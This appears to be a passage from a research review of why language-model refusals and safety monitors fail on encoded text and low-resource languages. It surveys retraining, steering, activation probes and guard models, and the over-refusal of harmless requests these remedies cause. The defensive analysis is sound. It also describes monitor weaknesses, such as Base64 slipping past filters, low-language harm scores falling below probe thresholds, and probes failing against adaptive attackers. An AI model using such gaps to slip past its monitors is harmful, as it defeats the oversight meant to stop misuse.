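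Safety filters make the evidence from newer models harder to interpret. When Sweigart sent the harmless Christopher message to Claude Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the chat. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, warns that Base64, hexadecimal text and even code version identifiers can trigger that model's filters by mistake. A commercial model may therefore appear to refuse an encoded request because the request's surface form triggered a filter, whether or not the model understood the request.

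By contrast, the two guards that Zhang and colleagues studied blocked no more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any true cipher. The researchers found little sign that either guard reacted to the mere appearance of encoded text. They also could not establish whether the guards had decoded the ciphers, so they report those cases as unmeasured rather than as failures to understand.

The researchers could separate understanding from action only for lighter encodings that leave much of the original text visible. Of 100 harmful prompts in one such encoding, the first guard labelled 8 safe even though a probe could detect the harm, and the second guard did so for 7. These figures were 17 and 23 when the probe's training data included the plain versions of the same prompts, which suggests that the probe had partly recognised individual prompts. Even the smaller figures show only that information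 about the harm was present, since the researchers did not test whether the guards used it. A guard only labels prompts, so its mistakes don't show whether a chat model would refuse the same requests.

The evidence is thinnest for current chat models that decode a request inside their layers. He et al. show that harmfulness can become readable in those layers, and Maskey et al. show that refusal can depend on a request's meaning when the model writes out the decoded text, but neither study measured both effects in the same model. A direct test would give a model harmful and closely matched harmless requests in an encoding it already reads well, with filters switched off and no reasoning trace. If the harmful requests projected strongly onto the harmfulness direction but the model still answered them, the failure would lie in the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

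## How can refusal be made to follow meaning instead of surface form?

Developers can train a model further, steer its internal states while it runs, or add a monitor that checks requests separately. Further training can teach a model to recognise harm that it currently misses. Steering and monitors that read the model's internal states can't do this, because they depend on what the model already represents, but they suit failures like Gemma's, where the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. Any of these remedies can also increase the number of harmless requests that are refused or blocked.

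### Does safety training in one language carry over?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained copies of the same models to refuse in different sets of languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and includes a refusal and a harmful answer for each harmful request. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer.

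The retraining started from two versions of Llama from which outside developers had removed the refusal direction. Before retraining, these models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests. The table shows the share of harmful answers afterwards. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

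| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Training on English alone prevented most harmful answers in every language, so refusal largely carried over. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the rate of harmful answers was still 9.1% in the lower-resource languages and 19.8% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough. NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, reports on its project page that training on all 12 languages worked best for both models. But the published rates show that English-only training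 worked better for the smaller model, with 2.5% harmful answers overall against 3.5%. The English set was a twelfth of the size of the full one, which may partly explain why English-only training did worse in the larger model.

The language of the replies may explain why the two models differ. After English-only training, the smaller model often answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian requests in another language, while the larger model nearly always replied in the language of the request. If the smaller model was mostly switching to English, it could use the English refusals it had just learned, whereas the larger model had to produce refusals in Slovenian. This would fit Nawal and colleagues' finding that commercial models gave more harmful replies when they had to answer in a language other than English. GPT-OSS-20B, a finished model, shows the same tendency. It gave harmful answers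 to at most 2% of the RefusEU requests, but almost always refused with one English sentence, whatever the language of the request.

Training the smaller model on one language at a time removes the difference in the amount of data. After English training, an average of 2.5% of answers across the 12 test languages were harmful, compared with 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. For seven of the other 11 languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, 6.2% of answers were harmful after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. The model trained on Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry, in which refusal directions from English worked in Bashkir and Tajik but directions from those languages worked poorly elsewhere.

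These experiments come close to testing whether English safety training can create refusals in other languages. But both models had received safety training before the removal, so the new examples may have restored an old mechanism instead of creating one.

Retraining changed scores on Global-MMLU by less than one percentage point in every language tested. It affected the smaller model's writing more, making it less fluent and less correct, mainly in the lower-resource languages. In those languages, translating the request into English and the reply back gave better text than answering directly. None of these measures counts refusals of harmless requests, although every training example taught the model to refuse.

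### Rewarding the same behaviour across translations

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a second objective to ordinary single-language safety training. This objective acts directly on the model's internal states, pushing the vectors for different translations of a prompt towards the same line. It requires only multilingual prompts, so developers don't have to collect large sets of good training examples in every language.

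In the toy model, whose coordinates are language, topic and harm, a harmful request could lie at (5, 2, 3) in English and at (−5, −3, 2) in French. A refusal direction learned in English would give the wrong value for the French request's harm. Pushing the two states towards one line would bring their topic and harm coordinates into agreement, and a refusal learned in English could then apply to both.

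The same pressure could shrink the language coordinate, which the model needs to reply in French, so a test of this method should also check the language of the replies. Aligning the model's states across languages may not be enough to make refusal transfer, either. In the Othello experiments, models with well-aligned states failed to transfer new learning from one language to another unless they always answered in a single language.

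Other methods train only selected parts of the model. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues find the attention heads most responsible for harmful output in each language and adjust them slightly. They report far fewer harmful replies, including in low-resource languages, without a loss of overall performance. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) targets pathways that several languages share. If refusal mostly depends on shared components, changing them could help many languages at once. Adjusting each language separately makes more sense if refusal fails in late, language-specific layers, as Kompella and Mahajan propose for Sarvam.

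### Learning to look past misleading wording

A request's surface form can also change within one language, for example through role-play or a misleading context. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to recognize the underlying request from material mostly unrelated to safety. They used 72,000 examples based on trick questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community. One of the questions is whether staying up late makes life longer, since it adds waking hours.

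The training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives each question with notes on the trap and how to resolve it, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers then gave some of the models safety training on 5,000 undisguised requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but on sensitive topics.

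The table shows averages over three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The harmful replies come from three tests with disguised requests and include replies that the grader labeled controversial. The harmless prompts are the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Added training | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Safety | 53.3% | 6.9% |
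| Trick questions, then safety | 41.4% | 8.5% |

Training on trick questions alone reduced harmful replies about as much as the safety training did, and the models also refused fewer harmless prompts. Combining the two reduced harmful replies the most but made the models refuse more harmless prompts. After training on trick questions alone, two of the models scored 4.9 and 6.7 percentage points lower on a programming test. With a stronger method of safety training, adding trick questions lowered harmful replies only from 17.4% to 15.1%. The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance.

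A language model judged whether each reasoning trace identified what the user was really asking for, and whether a safety rule then took control before any harmful planning began. Compared with safety training alone, the combination changed the rate of identifying the request by two points or less, but it raised the rate at which a safety rule took control by 14 to 16 points in all three models. The combined training therefore seems to have strengthened the link between recognising a request and refusing it, a link that Aziz and colleagues consider weak in low-resource languages. However, a written trace doesn't show what happens in the model's layers.

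### When should insensitivity to surface form transfer?

Wang, Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of when such training should help with a new disguise. They approximate a model's internal state for a prompt as

h = Wz + Vn,

where z represents what the request means, n represents its wording and framing, and W and V determine how strongly each affects the state. A disguise that preserves the meaning changes only n. If it changes n by δ, the state moves by Vδ, and the ideal model would have a V that ignores such changes.

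Training on varied trick questions teaches the model to ignore the kinds of surface variation that those questions contain. Let α be the angle between a new disguise and this familiar variation, 0° if the training covered it fully and 90° if it didn't cover it at all. In simplified notation, their result is

average movement of the state ≤ ρ(A cos α + L sin α),

where ρ is the size of the surface change, A is the model's remaining sensitivity to variation that the training covered, and L is its sensitivity to everything else. Suppose ρ is 1, A is 0.1 and L is 1. A fully covered disguise can then move the state by at most 0.1. At 30° the limit is already 0.59, and at 90° it is 1.

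A second result is that a request the model refuses by a wide margin in its plain form can undergo more of this movement before the model answers it. The model may answer requests near the cut-off after even a small change.

The formula gives an upper limit, so a model may still handle a disguise that its training never covered, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Training on Chinese wordplay and false premises probably doesn't cover changes of script or encoding. The theory also assumes that the disguise doesn't affect the meaning z, an assumption that fails if the model can't read the cipher. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not measure the angle or the sensitivities, and they treat the theory as a qualitative explanation. They report no separate results for low-resource languages or encodings.

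### Steering the model as it runs

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so developers can apply it to a finished model. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) steers models towards refusal in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, using only activations from English prompts. It reports that this restored refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by less than 0.35 percentage points.

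An exam score is poor evidence of how often a model refuses harmless requests, and adding a refusal direction to every Yoruba request would make the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. In the same paper, the direction did less damage on harmless prompts when it came from a sparse autoencoder than when it came from a difference of means.

Steering can be more selective if a classifier first identifies which requests need it. With Aziz and colleagues' recalibrated classifier, which used no examples from low-resource languages, models refused 10.1% of harmless prompts in those languages, compared with 29.5% and 31.5% under two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. However, models refused more of the harmful prompts under the earlier methods.

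Another option is to strengthen the harm signal and leave the decision to later layers. Kompella and Mahajan did this in Sarvam-30B, and few harmless requests became refusals. The effect depended heavily on the layer. In their comparison of layers, steering produced refusals for 93% of previously answered harmful prompts at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They also tried a direction taken from the point where the model begins its reply. It distinguished refusals from answers well, but adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five cases. A developer therefore can't choose a steering direction only by how well it separates refusals from answers.

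Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe a trade-off between controlling a model this way and keeping it safe. In the toy model, a direction meant to change the topic might be (0, 3, −1), and adding it would also lower the harm coordinate. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that much of the damage to safety comes from a component like this −1, which contributes little to the intended effect. Removing it from the toy direction leaves (0, 3, 0). The paper's method searches for a correction that keeps the intended effect and limits false refusals.

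### Monitors that read shared states

A monitor can block a request even if the model would have answered it. Many monitors are separate language models, which need their own training in each language and add computation to every request. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) instead use the states that the chat model has already computed. To find a layer where language matters little, they computed a "U-score", which compares how similar the states are for translations and for mismatched sentences, much as Wu and colleagues did.

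In Llama-3.3-70B, this score peaked at layer 57 of 81. A small neural network was trained to classify the states at that layer, using 2,800 English prompts translated into 52 other languages and rewritten in 20 encodings. Training included only half of these 73 forms. Average accuracy on four test sets was 73.4% with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer.

OMNIGUARD classified 86.2% of prompts correctly across the 53 natural languages and 73.1% across the 20 encodings. On forms absent from its training data, it averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a guard model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same languages. It was about 120 times faster than the next fastest guard they tested.

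OMNIGUARD's accuracy figures overstate its performance because several of the test sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On the two translated sets that also contain harmless text, OMNIGUARD scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below the original PolyGuard.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. In some languages and encodings, it identified harm fairly well though Llama could hardly tell whether a review was positive or negative. It may have picked up a rough sense of harm, or a cue such as length, which misled the probes in Zhang and colleagues' study of encodings. Verma, Hines and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may fail when the model doesn't understand the input. Encodings had much lower U-scores than natural languages, and a version for images caught only 0.4% of harmful requests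 shown as Base64 text. These results fit He and colleagues' finding that probes detected harm in ciphers reliably only after the model had learned to read them.

### Probes in a commercial product

Google uses probes on internal states to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because much legitimate security work looks similar.

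Long prompts were their main difficulty. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.94, and the probe misses the harm. Their alternative learns several ways of scoring tokens, takes the highest score from each, and adds these up, so harmless text can't dilute the signal.

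They also combined the probe with a language model. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one, and sends only the requests in between to the language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a combination can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, these error rates are highly uncertain.

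This design could miss harmful requests in languages where harm scores run low. If every score in Swahili fell by the same amount, some harmful requests would drop below the lower threshold and never reach the language model. Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts, conversations with several turns and known attacks, but they did not define any of their test sets by language or encoding. They warn that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data, and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

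*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how large this fragility can be within English. It trained probes on XSTest in four models and tested them on OR-Bench, another set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59–81% of the harmful prompts, 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of everyday instructions. Their AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the text.

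Moving the cut-off did not solve the problem, because a cut-off that caught 90% of harmful prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% on OR-Bench, where harmful prompts scored lower. The study also applied the same probes to versions of the models that had learned from another model's reasoning. AUROC barely changed, but the probes now flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer would therefore have to recheck the cut-off for each type of request and each new model, and probably for each language too.

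### Where the remedies have been tested

The table covers the studies that give enough detail to compare. RefusEU's lower-resource languages all have much more text available than Yoruba or Igala.

| Remedy | Low-resource languages | Encodings | Effect on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training on RefusEU (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | None as scarce as Yoruba | None | Refusals not measured |
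| Trick questions, then safety training (Wang and colleagues) | No separate results | No separate results | 8.5% of XSTest's safe prompts refused |
| Steering with a classifier (Aziz and colleagues) | Six | None | 10.1% of everyday instructions refused |
| Steering the harm signal (Kompella and Mahajan) | None; five major Indian languages | None | 4% changed from answered to refused |
| Classifier on shared states (Verma and colleagues) | Several of 53 languages | 20 | About a quarter of labels wrong on two mixed sets |
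| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | No separate results | No separate results | Tests included legitimate security requests |

The 10.1% for steering with a classifier would probably be higher for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Balani and Panda tested an English-trained probe on such requests in Amharic, and it did little better than chance.
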